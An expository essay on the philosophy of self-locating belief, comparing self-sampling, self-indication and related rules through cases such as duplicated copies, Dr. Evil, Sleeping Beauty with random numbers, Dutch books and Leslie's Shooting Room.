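Self-sampling can conflict with known chances. Suppose the laboratory makes copy 1 on Monday, tosses the coin that night, and makes the other 99 copies on Tuesday if it lands tails. When copy 1 reads its number on Monday, before the toss, its credence in tails under self-sampling should be only 1/101, although the coin is fair. Dogramaci and colleagues show that any self-sampling prior that gives the coin's outcomes their chances has this problem. Under self-indication, copy 1's credence in tails should be 1/2, which matches the coin's chance.

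The same feature of self-sampling leads to the Doomsday argument. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity in 2200. If survival would mean a billion times as many people, self-sampling makes someone living now about 99.9% confident that the device will go off.

The main objection to self-indication is that it favours any theory that posits a great many observers. If one theory predicts a trillion times as many people with our evidence as another, self-indication multiplies its odds by a trillion before anyone does an experiment. Isaacs and colleagues conclude that there is "no settled method", and that every precise theory they know of faces very serious objections.

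Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, try to keep part of each rule. They hold that an observer should reason as if chosen at random from all observers in the same subjective state, across many runs of a cosmological theory. In their example, a theory gives probability 1/3 to a universe with one such observer, who is about to have a heart attack, and probability 2/3 to a universe with two, only one of whom is about to have a heart attack. Three typical runs contain five such observers, of whom three have heart attacks, so each observer should assign probability 3/5 to having one. Azhar and colleagues point out that this conditional probability is well defined as long as the theory gives a positive probability to an observer in that state existing.

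They count observers in this way only within a single theory, and don't raise a theory's prior because it predicts more of them. In the laboratory case, this gives a credence of 1/2 in 100 copies after the message, because both outcomes of the coin toss belong to one theory. If there were instead two equally credible theories about how many copies the laboratory makes, the message would have probability 1 on one theory and 1/100 on the other, and the credence in 100 copies would fall to 1/101. On this view, a copy has to know whether its uncertainty is about chance or about which theory is true.

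### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Self-sampling and self-indication both treat the copies within one world equally. Elga gives the best-known defence of this in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when he learns from a message he knows to be true that his enemies have built a replica of his battlestation and put a duplicate of him inside. According to the message, the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, and the enemies will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now have a credence of 1/2 that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

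His principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals can't tell their situations apart. Because the principle only compares centred worlds within one possible world, it does not require anyone to take seriously a different possible world in which they are a lone brain in a vat. It also cannot settle whether the answer in the laboratory is 1/101 or 1/2, which depends on how to weigh one possible world against another.

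Elga argues for the principle by adding a coin toss. While a man called Al is asleep, experimenters toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they make a duplicate of him whatever the result. When Al wakes up, Elga makes three claims about his credences:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should also be 10% on the supposition that he is Al.
3. It should still be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

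Claims 2 and 3 can both be true only if "tails and I am Al" is as likely as "tails and I am the duplicate", so each has a probability of 45%. By claim 2, "heads and I am Al" has a probability of 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate". So Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

To support claim 3, Elga describes a variant in which the experimenters wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes up has learnt nothing about the coin, because that person was certain beforehand that someone would wake up with exactly these memories.

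But claim 3 is very close to the conclusion. Suppose Al's credence in being Al is 0.8 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Then his credence in heads on the supposition in claim 3 is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Someone who thinks that remembering Al's childhood is some evidence of being Al will accept that figure, and in the variant will wake up more confident that the coin landed heads. Elga considers and rejects such a view, but his argument gives its supporters little reason to change their minds.

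He is also uneasy that, under the principle, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats that had his experiences and faced torture if they did surrender. His enemies could have replied with thousands of their own, and so on.

### Whether reason requires equal shares

If ten ordinary people drew room numbers from a hat, the draw would give each of them a 1/10 chance of being in room 7. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating, because the possibilities belong to different possible worlds, one for each way the draw could turn out. The ten copies have pure self-locating uncertainty, because all ten possibilities belong to the same world and no process like a draw placed a particular copy in room 7.

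Adlam argues that reason doesn't require any particular division of credence in the pure case. The argument starts from another of Bertrand's puzzles, which shows that giving equal credence to every possibility leads to different answers depending on how one divides them. If someone drops a needle on a floor, for example, one can treat equal ranges of its angle to the floorboards as equally likely, or equal ranges of the distance it spans across them. These give different probabilities that the needle will cross a crack. People who drop needles usually don't aim at the cracks, so equal ranges of angle are the right choice, as experiments can confirm. If they did aim, another division would be right, so how to apply indifference depends on the process that produces the outcome.

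In the pure case there is no such process, so Adlam thinks nothing could make one way of dividing credence correct. An agent could divide it equally among copies or equally among kilograms of body mass. Adlam describes five copies who spend a year in comas and are fed in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. If their masses end up in the same proportions, a copy who divides credence equally among copies will have a credence of 1/5 in being the heaviest, while one who divides it equally among kilograms will have a credence of 10/18, or about 0.56.

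This resembles the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox in that both involve a choice of partition, but Adlam's copies need the partition to have a prior, while the agent on the globe already has a complete prior and needs the partition to update it. Once the copies have a prior that gives each of them positive probability, they can update on any message by the ratio formula.

In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes defends equal shares partly on the ground that the principle specifies which division to use, one cell for each centred world. He adds that two hypotheses about which copy one is agree on every fact about the world, so neither can be simpler or explain more than the other. Adlam replies that one could just as well adopt a principle that the faces of a die are always equally likely. That principle also specifies a division, but it is false of loaded dice. Adlam also thinks that where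 no reason could ever favour one copy, the lack of a reason doesn't support equal shares.

Azhar and colleagues give a different argument for indifference, that it maximizes the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. Adlam's paper contains a reply to arguments of this kind. Before one can say that a rule leads to true beliefs, one must say whose beliefs count and by how much, and that choice already determines the credences. Using the fraction of observers who are right counts each observer equally, and whether to do so is the point in dispute.

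Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair faces risk, while someone with no idea how likely an outcome is faces uncertainty, and a credence of 1/2 may suit only the first. As Builes reports, Weatherson suggests using a range of credences instead. In the laboratory, let s be copy 1's share of the tails world. If the worlds keep their ordinary probabilities, the credence in 100 copies after the message is s/(1 + s). An equal share of 1/100 gives 1/101, and a share of 1/2 gives 1/3. If s can be anything from 0 to 1, that credence can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Builes replies that, on the usual way of comparing such ranges, a person in one of two identical rooms would then not be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they are in the first room.

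If Adlam is right, two copies can rationally have different values of s, but a copy that has settled on a value has a definite posterior. The view also covers only pure cases. A later version of *Against Self-Location* (2024) accepts that there are rational constraints on updating superficially self-locating credences, and suggests that much of the existing literature may be about such credences.

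### Bias against being deceived

Indifference can also lead to scepticism about the external world. Some cosmological theories predict enormous numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, have a moment of random experience and vanish. If a theory predicts that most observers with our evidence are Boltzmann brains, indifference implies that either the theory is wrong or we are probably hallucinating.

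Dogramaci and colleagues examine whether giving deceived observers a smaller share of the ur-prior avoids the problem. With a discount factor of 0.1, a deceived observer gets a tenth of the share that an undeceived observer in the same world gets. Dr. Evil's duplicate is deceived about where he is, so anyone who has read the message should be 10/11 confident that he is Dr. Evil.

The discount can also affect what a copy concludes about the world. Suppose copies 2 to 100 in the tails world live in a simulation and don't know it. Under self-sampling with the discount, copy 1's share of that world rises from 1/100 to 1/10.9, and its credence in 100 copies after the message rises from about 1% to about 8%. Self-indication still gives 1/2, because copy 1 is undeceived in both worlds.

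This bias distorts credences even when there are no duplicates. Suppose that an agent with its eyes closed is certain that the wall in front of it will look red when it opens them. It gives a 1% credence to the wall being white under trick lighting, in which case it will be deceived once it looks. When it sees red, the discount reduces the weight of the trick from 0.01 to 0.001 and leaves the weight of the normal case at 0.99. Under self-indication with the discount, its credence in the trick therefore drops to about 0.1%. The agent can make itself more confident that the lighting is normal just by looking, even though it was already certain of what it would see.

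The agent could avoid this if such ordinary illusions didn't count as deception. Dogramaci and colleagues consider defining a deceived observer as one whose rational credences are inaccurate, but this would be circular, since the discount is supposed to help determine which credences are rational. They don't know of a principled definition that discounts Boltzmann brains but not the person looking at the wall, and they don't claim to have settled whether bias is better than indifference.

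### Whether there is anything to be uncertain about

A more radical view is that copies who know everything about their world have nothing left to be uncertain about. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) has a doctor express this view. A dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him asks whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor calls this "a non-question", because the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a program later.

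This view works well enough for the ten copies, who know in advance what every screen will show. It is harder to apply when a coin toss determines whether there is one copy or 100, because the number of copies is a fact about the world, and a copy that reads "You are copy 1" must have some credence about that number. If self-locating evidence is a confusion, the copy has learnt only that somebody read those words. Somebody was certain to read them either way, so the copy's credence in 100 copies should stay at 1/2.

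Isaacs and colleagues call the general form of this rule compartmentalized conditionalization. It gives 1/2 both before and after the message, which no single ur-prior can do if it gives every copy positive probability. To give 1/2 after the message, the ur-prior must assign copy 1 the same probability in both worlds. To give 1/2 before the message as well, it must assign probability zero to each of copies 2 to 100, so that they add nothing to the probability of the tails world. Dogramaci and colleagues prove a general result of this kind.

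The rule also gives an implausible answer in a case that Isaacs and colleagues adapt from Ruth Weintraub. Three people will exist however a fair coin lands. If it lands heads, one sees a red light and two see green; if tails, two see red and one sees green. Someone who sees red seems to have good evidence for tails, at odds of two to one. But somebody was certain to see red, so the rule leaves the probability of tails at 1/2. A sceptic about self-locating evidence could reply that if the three people existed beforehand and drew lots for the lights, the chances in the draw would justify the odds of two to one. That reply does not apply if they are duplicates made after the toss.

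Müller rejects the doctor's view, but also denies that an agent is one of its copies without knowing which. On his theory, an agent at a given moment is an abstract pattern of information, which all the copies realize equally. Whether the agent is really a Boltzmann brain is then an ill-defined question, but what it should expect to experience next has an objective answer. That answer comes from applying a universal method of induction to the pattern, and it doesn't depend on how many copies there are. The simplest version of the theory bases this method on Solomonoff induction and assumes that the pattern only grows, one bit at a time, so it does not yet cover agents that lose information.

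## Copies with continuous experiences or labels

The ten copies in the laboratory could use the ratio formula because their screens could show only ten possible messages. If each copy instead sees a number that can take any value between 0 and 1, every possible number has probability zero, so each copy faces null evidence and self-locating uncertainty at once. The standard puzzle for studying this combination involves one person who wakes up several times, rather than several copies.

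### Sleeping Beauty and the random number

On Sunday, researchers explain an experiment to Beauty and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. Whatever the result, they wake her on Monday, and that evening they give her a drug that makes her forget the day. They wake her again on Tuesday if the coin landed tails, but let her sleep through Tuesday if it landed heads. When Beauty wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

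Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew all along that she would wake up. Thirders answer 1/3. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, sets out Elga's argument for the thirder answer. If someone tells Beauty that it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin that evening. If someone tells her that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. So "heads and Monday", "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" must each have probability 1/3. The two camps disagree about the self-locating prior, much as proponents of self-sampling and self-indication do for copies.

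Suppose that at each awakening a screen shows Beauty a number drawn uniformly from [0,1], independently of everything else. She sees exactly 0.3. Whether this is relevant to the coin depends on how she describes what she has learnt. To use the ratio formula, we replace 0.3 with a short interval of length ε around it.

Beauty might say that *some awakening shows a number in the interval*. On heads there is one number, so this has probability ε. On tails there are two, and they both miss the interval with probability (1 − ε)², so it has probability 2ε − ε². Since the coin is fair, the probability of heads is

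ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1/(3 − ε),

which is 0.334 when ε is 0.01 and tends to 1/3 as the interval shrinks.

She might say instead that *the first awakening shows a number in the interval*. This has probability ε however the coin lands, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. It also stays at 1/2 if she says that *an awakening picked at random shows a number in the interval*, because the number is uniformly distributed at every awakening.

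Each description would fit a friend outside the experiment. The friend could set a bell in advance to ring if any awakening shows a number between 0.295 and 0.305. If it rings, the friend's credence in heads should drop to 0.334. A friend who reads the screen from Monday or from a randomly chosen awakening should stay at 1/2. Beauty is in none of these positions. She didn't choose 0.3 in advance, she doesn't know whether this is her first awakening, and we aren't told that anyone picked it at random.

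### Overlapping evidence

The friend with the bell has a proper partition, because the bell either rings or doesn't. It rings with probability about 0.015. If it stays silent, the friend's credence in heads rises slightly, to 0.5025, and the two possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, average to 1/2. But if Beauty treats whatever number she sees as showing that some awakening has that number, her credence in heads will always be 1/3, so her possible credences can't average to 1/2.

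This happens because the events "some awakening shows x" overlap. If the screen shows 0.3 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday, the events for x = 0.3 and x = 0.8 both occur. The events therefore don't form a partition, so Kolmogorov's definition doesn't apply to them directly. If we divide [0,1] into 100 equal intervals, the probability that some awakening shows a number in a given interval, summed over all the intervals, is about 1.5.

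One can still place a single event of this kind in a partition. Let D be the distance from 0.3 to the nearest number that any awakening shows, so that D is zero exactly when some awakening shows 0.3. Very small values of D are twice as likely on tails as on heads, so the continuous version gives heads probability 1/3 when D = 0. But a device could report D on heads and 2D on tails. It would read zero in exactly the same cases, but very small readings would be equally likely on heads and tails. The probability of heads given a reading of zero would then be 1/2. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox again, because the same null event gets different conditional probabilities in two partitions.

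Overlap causes trouble even without null events. Suppose the researchers always wake Beauty on both days and each day show her the result of a fresh toss of a fair coin. If she sees heads and conditions on "some awakening shows heads", three of the four possible pairs of results remain, and the tosses match in only one of them. Her credence in a match drops from 1/2 to 1/3. It would drop by the same amount if she saw tails. The sensible answer is surely 1/2, since the two tosses are independent. Halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree here, because every possible world contains two awakenings.

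*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) gives a counterexample to the principle behind this mistake. Under the Halfer Rule, as under compartmentalized conditionalization, an agent updates its beliefs about the world only on the part of its evidence that is about the world.

Barlow finds the same mistake in a paper by the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. They imagine a universe that goes through N cycles, each either red or blue. Observers exist in any given cycle with probability p. One theory says that every cycle is red, the other that only M are, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Observers in one cycle see that it is red. Hartle and Srednicki in effect condition on the event that observers in some cycle see red. If N is 1,000, M is 1 and p is close to 1, this event is almost certain on both theories, so the theory with a single red cycle keeps a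 probability of about 1/2. Barlow calculates that it should fall to 1/1001, for halfers as well as thirders. He also points out that the probabilities Hartle and Srednicki would assign to "we see red" and "we see blue" can add up to more than 1.

### "My number is x"

Barlow avoids the overlap by using centred worlds, each of which pairs a state of the world with a location. Beauty sees only one number at each awakening, so "my number is 0.3" and "my number is 0.8" exclude each other, even if she sees both numbers during the experiment. The events "my number is x" form a partition, and Kolmogorov's definition applies to them.

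Suppose that before looking at the screen, Beauty has credence a in "heads and Monday", b in "tails and Monday" and c in "tails and Tuesday". In each case her number has density 1 at every value. Bayes' rule with densities multiplies a, b and c by 1, so they do not change, and this is the only continuous version of her conditional credences. A thirder still has credence 1/3 in heads, and a halfer still has 1/2.

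The screen can also carry information. Suppose Tuesday's number has density 2x instead, which makes high numbers more likely. If Beauty sees 0.9, she should multiply her credence in Tuesday by 1.8 before rescaling. A thirder's credence in heads then falls from 1/3 to 1/3.8, or about 0.26, and a halfer's falls from 0.5 to 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. The evidence has probability zero, but each has a definite update, and they still disagree only because their priors differ.

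Barlow proves general formulas for a finite set of possible observations. For a thirder, the probability of a hypothesis given one's own observation depends on how many observers are expected to make that observation if the hypothesis is true. A halfer uses the expected fraction of observers instead. If the screen can show 100 equally likely numbers, the expected number of awakenings with a particular number on the screen is 0.01 on heads and 0.02 on tails, so the thirder's probability of heads is 1/3. The expected fraction is 0.01 in both cases, so the halfer's probability of heads is 1/2. Both answers stay the same if the screen can show more equally likely numbers.

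The formulas also explain why "some awakening shows x" led to the thirder's answer. Barlow proves that if no two observers can see the same value, a thirder who learns "my value is x" has the same credences about the world as an outsider who learns that some observer sees x. Two independent uniform numbers almost never coincide, so the two calculations agree in the limit. They differ when values can repeat, as the tosses could in the two-day experiment.

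The prior over centres has to come from somewhere. The post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* objects that thirders don't get theirs by conditioning Beauty's earlier credences on anything new, but construct it from scratch. Barlow agrees that the axioms of probability can't derive Beauty's credences from the chances an outsider would use. He considers three principles that could help:

- *Indifference*: if Beauty knows exactly which awakenings occur, she should think each of them equally likely to be the present one.
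- *Equivalent information*: if an outsider phones Beauty on a day chosen in advance and they share everything they know, they should agree about the world.
- *The Principal Principle*: before she learns which day it is, Beauty's credences about the world should match the chances, given that she wakes at least once.

Barlow proves that all three can hold only if the number of awakenings is the same in every world that has any. In the original experiment, only the thirder's prior satisfies the first two. The halfer's prior satisfies indifference and the Principal Principle, but after a phone call on Monday it makes Beauty 2/3 confident of heads while the caller stays at 1/2. Barlow takes this as a strong reason to prefer the thirder's prior, though he accepts that this prior also favors theories with many observers, which is unwelcome. The random number does not help settle the dispute.

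### Histories and moments

Halpern borrows a framework from computer science in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2018). A run is a complete history of a system, and a point is a run together with a time. Runs correspond to possible worlds and points to centred worlds. Halpern starts with probabilities for runs and asks how to derive probabilities for points from them.

Halpern compares two methods. One, which he developed with Mark Tuttle, conditions on the runs that pass through at least one point the agent can't rule out. When Beauty wakes, both the heads run and the tails run pass through such a point, so heads has probability 1/2. Halpern and Tuttle assign no probability to "tails and Monday", because the description of the experiment doesn't determine how to divide the other half between Monday and Tuesday. The other method, which Halpern names after Elga, treats points as self-indication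 treats copies, so each of the three awakenings gets 1/3.

The methods respond differently to the random number. Suppose again that the screen has 100 possible values. The runs that pass through a point where Beauty sees 30 are those in which some awakening shows 30, so the Halpern–Tuttle method now gives heads a probability of 1/2.99, or about 0.334. An irrelevant number has moved Beauty from the halfer's answer almost to the thirder's. With infinitely many digits, the set of runs would be null, and the sets for different numbers would overlap. The Elga method gives 1/3 before and after the number appears, because it assigns probabilities to points and the possible numbers partition the points.

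A halfer can also avoid the jump by first splitting the probability of tails equally between the two awakenings and then conditioning on "my number is 30". But this requires a prior over single awakenings, which Halpern and Tuttle declined to supply.

Halpern attributes the difficulty to Beauty not knowing the time, not to her memory loss. The same problem arises for a program that never forgets but has no clock. When agents always know the time, each run contains only one point that they can't rule out, so the two methods agree.

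### Full non-indexical conditioning

One well-known solution to the puzzle relies on overlapping evidence. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, holds that people should condition on everything they know, including every detail of their memories, but only on the fact that *someone* has those memories, not on the indexical information that they are that person.

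Neal points out that Beauty's awakenings will never be exactly alike. A fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and her heart rate will differ. These details play the same role as the random number. Let ε be the probability that she has exactly her present experiences on a given day. She has them at some time with probability ε on heads and 2ε − ε² on tails, so her credence in heads should be 1/(3 − ε). Since ε is tiny for any real person, this is practically 1/3.

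Details can change the answer even when they seem irrelevant to the question. In another of Neal's examples, an experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely, and you are one of them. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, 20 subjects become about 7 times as likely as one. If you also include your age, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding, 20 subjects become 20 times as likely as one, because each subject adds another small chance that someone exactly like you takes part. Neal thinks only the second answer is correct. Adding details also corrects the result in the two-day experiment, bringing Beauty's credence that the tosses match from 1/3 back to almost 1/2.

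The rule's main attraction is that it needs no prior over centres, but it gives the thirder's answer only to agents with rich experiences. Suppose Beauty is a program whose only input after waking is a series of random bits. Before the first bit, her two awakenings on tails are identical, so ε is 1 and her credence in heads is 1/2. Whatever the values of the bits, her credence is 2/5 after one bit, 4/11 after two, and 0.3334 after ten.

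The post *Anthropics* presents this as an inconsistency, because the agent can predict how its credence will change. In its example, a universe contains either one copy of you or many. If the larger number is 100, then before anyone sees any bits, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that there is only one copy. After each copy has seen a long independent series of bits, that probability is close to 1/101. If every copy then forgets all but one bit, it rises to about 1/3, and if they forget that bit too, it returns to 1/2.

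A bookie can guarantee that an agent following the rule loses money. At each awakening, the bookie sells the program, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads, then shows it one bit and buys the ticket back for 0.40. The program loses 0.10 each time. A program with a fixed prior over centres, whether a halfer's or a thirder's, would not change its price after seeing the bit.

One commenter on *Anthropics* replied that this is just the original puzzle, in which a thirder's credence also moves predictably, from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking. Another answered that in the new example, nobody loses memories or gains copies between the two credences. That seems a real difference. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* defends the shift by saying that as Beauty sees more bits, her perceptions become more likely to identify "today" uniquely. This explains why the rule behaves as it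 does, but it doesn't stop the bookie from making a profit.

Neal could reply that real observers are never in this position, since their experiences are already rich when they wake up. He thinks that a person arguably can't, even in principle, have exactly the same experiences twice, and he warns against relying on fantastic assumptions. This reply is good for people but weaker for software, because a program can restart from the same saved state and receive the same input. Barlow, who suggests running the experiment with AI systems, notes that their cells could be virtual and that the researchers could control everything they observe.

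Neal supports the answer 1/3 by adding a Prince, whom the researchers wake in the same room on both days, however the coin lands, and who also forgets Monday. When he finds Beauty awake, he should give heads probability 1/3, because on heads she would be awake on only one of his two days. They have the same information, so Beauty should agree with him. But if the Prince is also a program with no distinguishing experiences, he should give heads probability 1/2 under Neal's rule, because he is certain to find her awake at least once however the coin lands. He reaches 1/3 in that case only by treating "I find her awake *now*" as evidence, which means using centred worlds.

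### Dutch books with overlapping evidence

The bookie's profit is an instance of a general result. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* describes a room containing one object, which is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Suppose you think these three equally likely. When you go in, you will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere, and nothing else. If you update by the ratio formula, your credence in a green sphere will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 in both cases. A bookie can therefore buy a ticket on "green sphere" from you for 1/3 beforehand and sell it back for 1/2 afterwards, so you are certain to lose 1/6.

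If you were instead going to learn the object's colour, whatever it was, the possible pieces of evidence would form a partition, and you could avoid a Dutch book only by moving to 1/2 on learning "green". So avoiding a Dutch book requires different updates from the same prior and evidence, depending on what else you might have learnt. The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox concerns evidence with probability zero, but "green" has probability 2/3, so if a rational agent must avoid Dutch books, premise 3 fails even for some evidence with positive probability. Gallow concludes more cautiously that one cannot use Dutch books to defend the view that rational updating depends only on the prior and the evidence.

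Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield propose conditioning on "my total evidence is that the object is green" instead of "the object is green". Statements about one's total evidence form a partition. If the experimenters are equally likely to reveal the colour or the shape when the object is a green sphere, learning "green" leaves the probability of a green sphere at 1/3, and the bookie makes nothing. Different chances of revealing the colour give different updates that also avoid a Dutch book, so avoiding Dutch books doesn't single out one update.

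Gallow objects that people don't always know what their total evidence is. After a brief glimpse of a distant clock with no markings, you may have learnt that the hand lies within some range without knowing exactly which one. Beauty has less difficulty because, when she sees 0.3 on the screen, she knows that she sees it. She can therefore condition on "my number is 0.3", which plays the same role as Hild and Schoenfield's statement.

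### A continuum of copies

The numbers so far came from a random draw at each awakening, but they could also be permanent labels. For example, a laboratory could have a copy for every number in [0,1], each in a room with its number on the outside of the door.

Indifference gives less guidance here than it did with ten copies. If a copy spreads its credence evenly over the labels, it gives probability zero to being any particular copy. The same is true if it uses the density 2x, which makes high labels more likely. Equal credence for each copy therefore doesn't determine the prior. The agent also needs a way of measuring sets of copies, such as the length of an interval of labels.

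Suppose the copy has settled on the even distribution. Someone has also set a dial in the laboratory at random to a value between 0 and 1, independently of the labels. If the copy learns "my label is 0.3", the possible labels form a natural partition. The label is independent of the dial, so the copy's credence that the dial is above 1/2 stays at 1/2.

Cosmologists face a version of this when they ask what value of a physical constant observers should expect to find. In one of Barlow's examples, a multiverse may contain a universe for each value of the constant on a fine grid, and the average number of observers in a universe depends on the constant's value there. As the grid becomes finer, the probability of finding any particular value tends to zero, but the distribution of values approaches a definite density. For a thirder, this density is proportional to the average number of observers.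 If universes with values below 1/2 have three times as many observers on average as the others, the thirder is 3/4 confident of finding a value below 1/2. A halfer's credence is almost the same if there are very many universes, but stays close to 1/2 if there is unlikely to be more than one.

Suppose the copy in the laboratory learns only that its label equals the dial's setting. The label and the setting are independent and uniform, like the speeds of the two projectiles, so the copy's credence that the dial is set above 1/2 can again be 1/2 or 3/4, depending on whether it measures the closeness of the two numbers by their difference or their ratio.

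With 1,000 copies and 1,000 possible dial settings, counting copies supports 1/2. Exactly one copy matches the dial at each setting, and each copy has a share of 1/1,000, so a match is equally likely at every setting. In the continuum, exactly one copy still matches at each setting, but its share is zero. Knowing that each world contains one matching copy then does not determine how to weigh it against the matching copies in other worlds.

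A finite version of the laboratory shows what could determine this. Suppose there are a million copies with evenly spaced labels, and a lamp lights in every room whose label is close enough to the dial's setting. If "close enough" means a difference of at most 0.01, about 20,000 lamps light whether the dial is at 0.1 or 0.9, so a copy that sees its lamp light should keep its credence at about 1/2. If it means that the ratio of label to setting is within 1% of 1, about 2,000 lamps light when the dial is at 0.1 and 18,000 when it is at 0.9, so the copy should raise its credence to about 3/4. Self-sampling and self-indication agree on both answers because the number of copies doesn't depend on the setting.

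A copy that is unsure about the wiring can update by averaging over the possible wirings, like the agent that didn't know whether its detector checked a sum or a ratio. If the copy knows of no lamp or other mechanism, and learns only that its label equals the setting exactly, it has to choose a measure of closeness before it can update.

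## Infinitely many copies and the Shooting Room

A copy with a label between 0 and 1 can spread its credence evenly over the interval by using length to measure sets of labels. Suppose instead that the laboratory has one copy for each positive integer. All the rooms look alike, so a copy that follows indifference would give every number the same credence, which no countably additive prior allows.

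### Why no uniform prior exists

Let k be the credence that a copy gives to each number. The copy is certain that it has some number, so countable additivity requires k + k + k + … to equal 1, but the sum is zero if k is zero and infinite if k is positive. The same problem arises for equal credences over the days of an endless past, such as the Eternal Coin's.

A countably additive prior must therefore heavily favour some finite list of numbers, giving them a total credence above 0.99 and leaving less than 0.01 for the infinitely many others. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, reports that Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability, thought it strange for a purely formal axiom to require such a bias. De Finetti imagined a lottery with a ticket for every whole number. He thought a person should be free to consider all the tickets equally likely, so he rejected countable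 additivity as a general rule.

Pruss (2013) argues in *The Measure Problem* that observers with the same evidence shouldn't think they are more likely to be in one position than another. If one copy thinks it is more likely to be number 1 than number 2, every other copy will reason the same way about itself. The copies will then disagree about which of them is number 1, despite having the same evidence.

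### Giving up countable additivity

Finite additivity requires probabilities to add up only for finitely many exclusive events, so a copy can give credence zero to each number and credence one to having some number. A copy could also give each number the same infinitesimal credence.

Assigning zero credence to each number doesn't determine the credence in having an even number. Howson notes that many distributions count as uniform. One natural method is to take the share of even numbers among the first n and let n grow, which gives 1/2. But if we list the copies in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, the same method gives 1/3.

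Pruss doubts that any order could be relevant. Suppose one of infinitely many red and blue balls has your name inside it, and you get a million dollars if it is blue. Lining the balls up so that red ones are very rare surely doesn't improve your chances. But no probability measure can ignore order completely. The natural numbers split into three infinite sets according to their remainder when divided by 3. For each set, some reshuffling of the numbers swaps it with the other two combined. If reshuffling never changed a probability, each set would have probability 1/2, and the three probabilities would add up to 3/2.

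A uniform prior can also make an agent's credences move in a direction it can predict. Howson discusses an example by Lester Dubins that also works for copies. Suppose a copy gives credence 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about how it got its number. On the first, every number was equally likely. On the second, number n had probability 1/2^n. The message "You are copy 7" has probability zero on the first hypothesis and 1/128 on the second, so a copy that reads it should become certain of the second. The same would happen with any other number, so the copy knows before looking that its credence in the first hypothesis will fall from 1/2 to zero. A bookie can sell the copy a ticket that pays 1 if the first hypothesis is true for 0.50, then buy it back for nothing.

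The ratio formula applies to every message in this example, so the copy's update is well defined, but its possible posteriors don't average to its prior. De Finetti regarded such results as surprises that people would get used to. Howson thinks they come very close to contradiction, and proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity: if each of a countable list of propositions has probability one, so does their conjunction. This rule excludes de Finetti's lottery, in which each ticket has probability one of losing although one of them must win.

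This indeterminacy differs from the choice between versions. Ann and Bob's posteriors could differ only on a null set of observations, but that result depended on countable additivity. Under a uniform prior over copies, each label has probability zero, although the labels together have probability one. Two rules that differ only at null labels can therefore differ at every label. No countably additive prior treats all the copies alike, but if the copy chooses one anyway, the ratio formula gives it a definite posterior for every label with positive credence.

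### The Shooting Room

The philosopher John Leslie devised a puzzle in which this affects a person's credence about an ordinary roll of two dice. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, describe it as follows. An executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two fair dice. On a double six, he kills everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise he lets them go and repeats the process with nine new people, then ninety, then nine hundred, and so on until he rolls a double six. The population is infinite, so he never runs out of people.

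The game ends with probability one, because the chance of n rolls without a double six is (35/36)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. When it ends, 90% of the people who entered are in the final group, or 100% if the game ended in the first round.

George enters the room, not knowing which round it is. He will die only if the next roll is a double six, so his credence that he will die should be 1/36. His mother, Tracy, knows that he entered and then hears that the game has ended. At least 90% of the players died, and she has no other information about George's round, so a credence of 0.9 that he died seems reasonable. But she already gave probability one to the game ending, so learning that it ended shouldn't change her credences.

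### George's chances under a countably additive prior

Bartha and Hitchcock make the problem precise by supposing that each person has a draft number and that the executioner calls people in numerical order. Number 1 enters in the first round, numbers 2 to 10 in the second, 11 to 100 in the third, and so on. George and Tracy share a prior over his number and take that number to be independent of the dice.

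Let q_n be their credence that George's number belongs to round n. The executioner reaches round n only if the first n − 1 rolls are not double sixes, so

P(George enters) = the sum over n of q_n × (35/36)^(n−1),

P(George dies) = the sum over n of q_n × (35/36)^(n−1) × 1/36.

Each term in the second sum is 1/36 of the matching term in the first, so George's probability of dying, given that he enters, is 1/36 whatever the values of q_n. The ratio formula applies because he enters with positive probability. The news that the game has ended does not change this probability, and Tracy's credence should also be 1/36.

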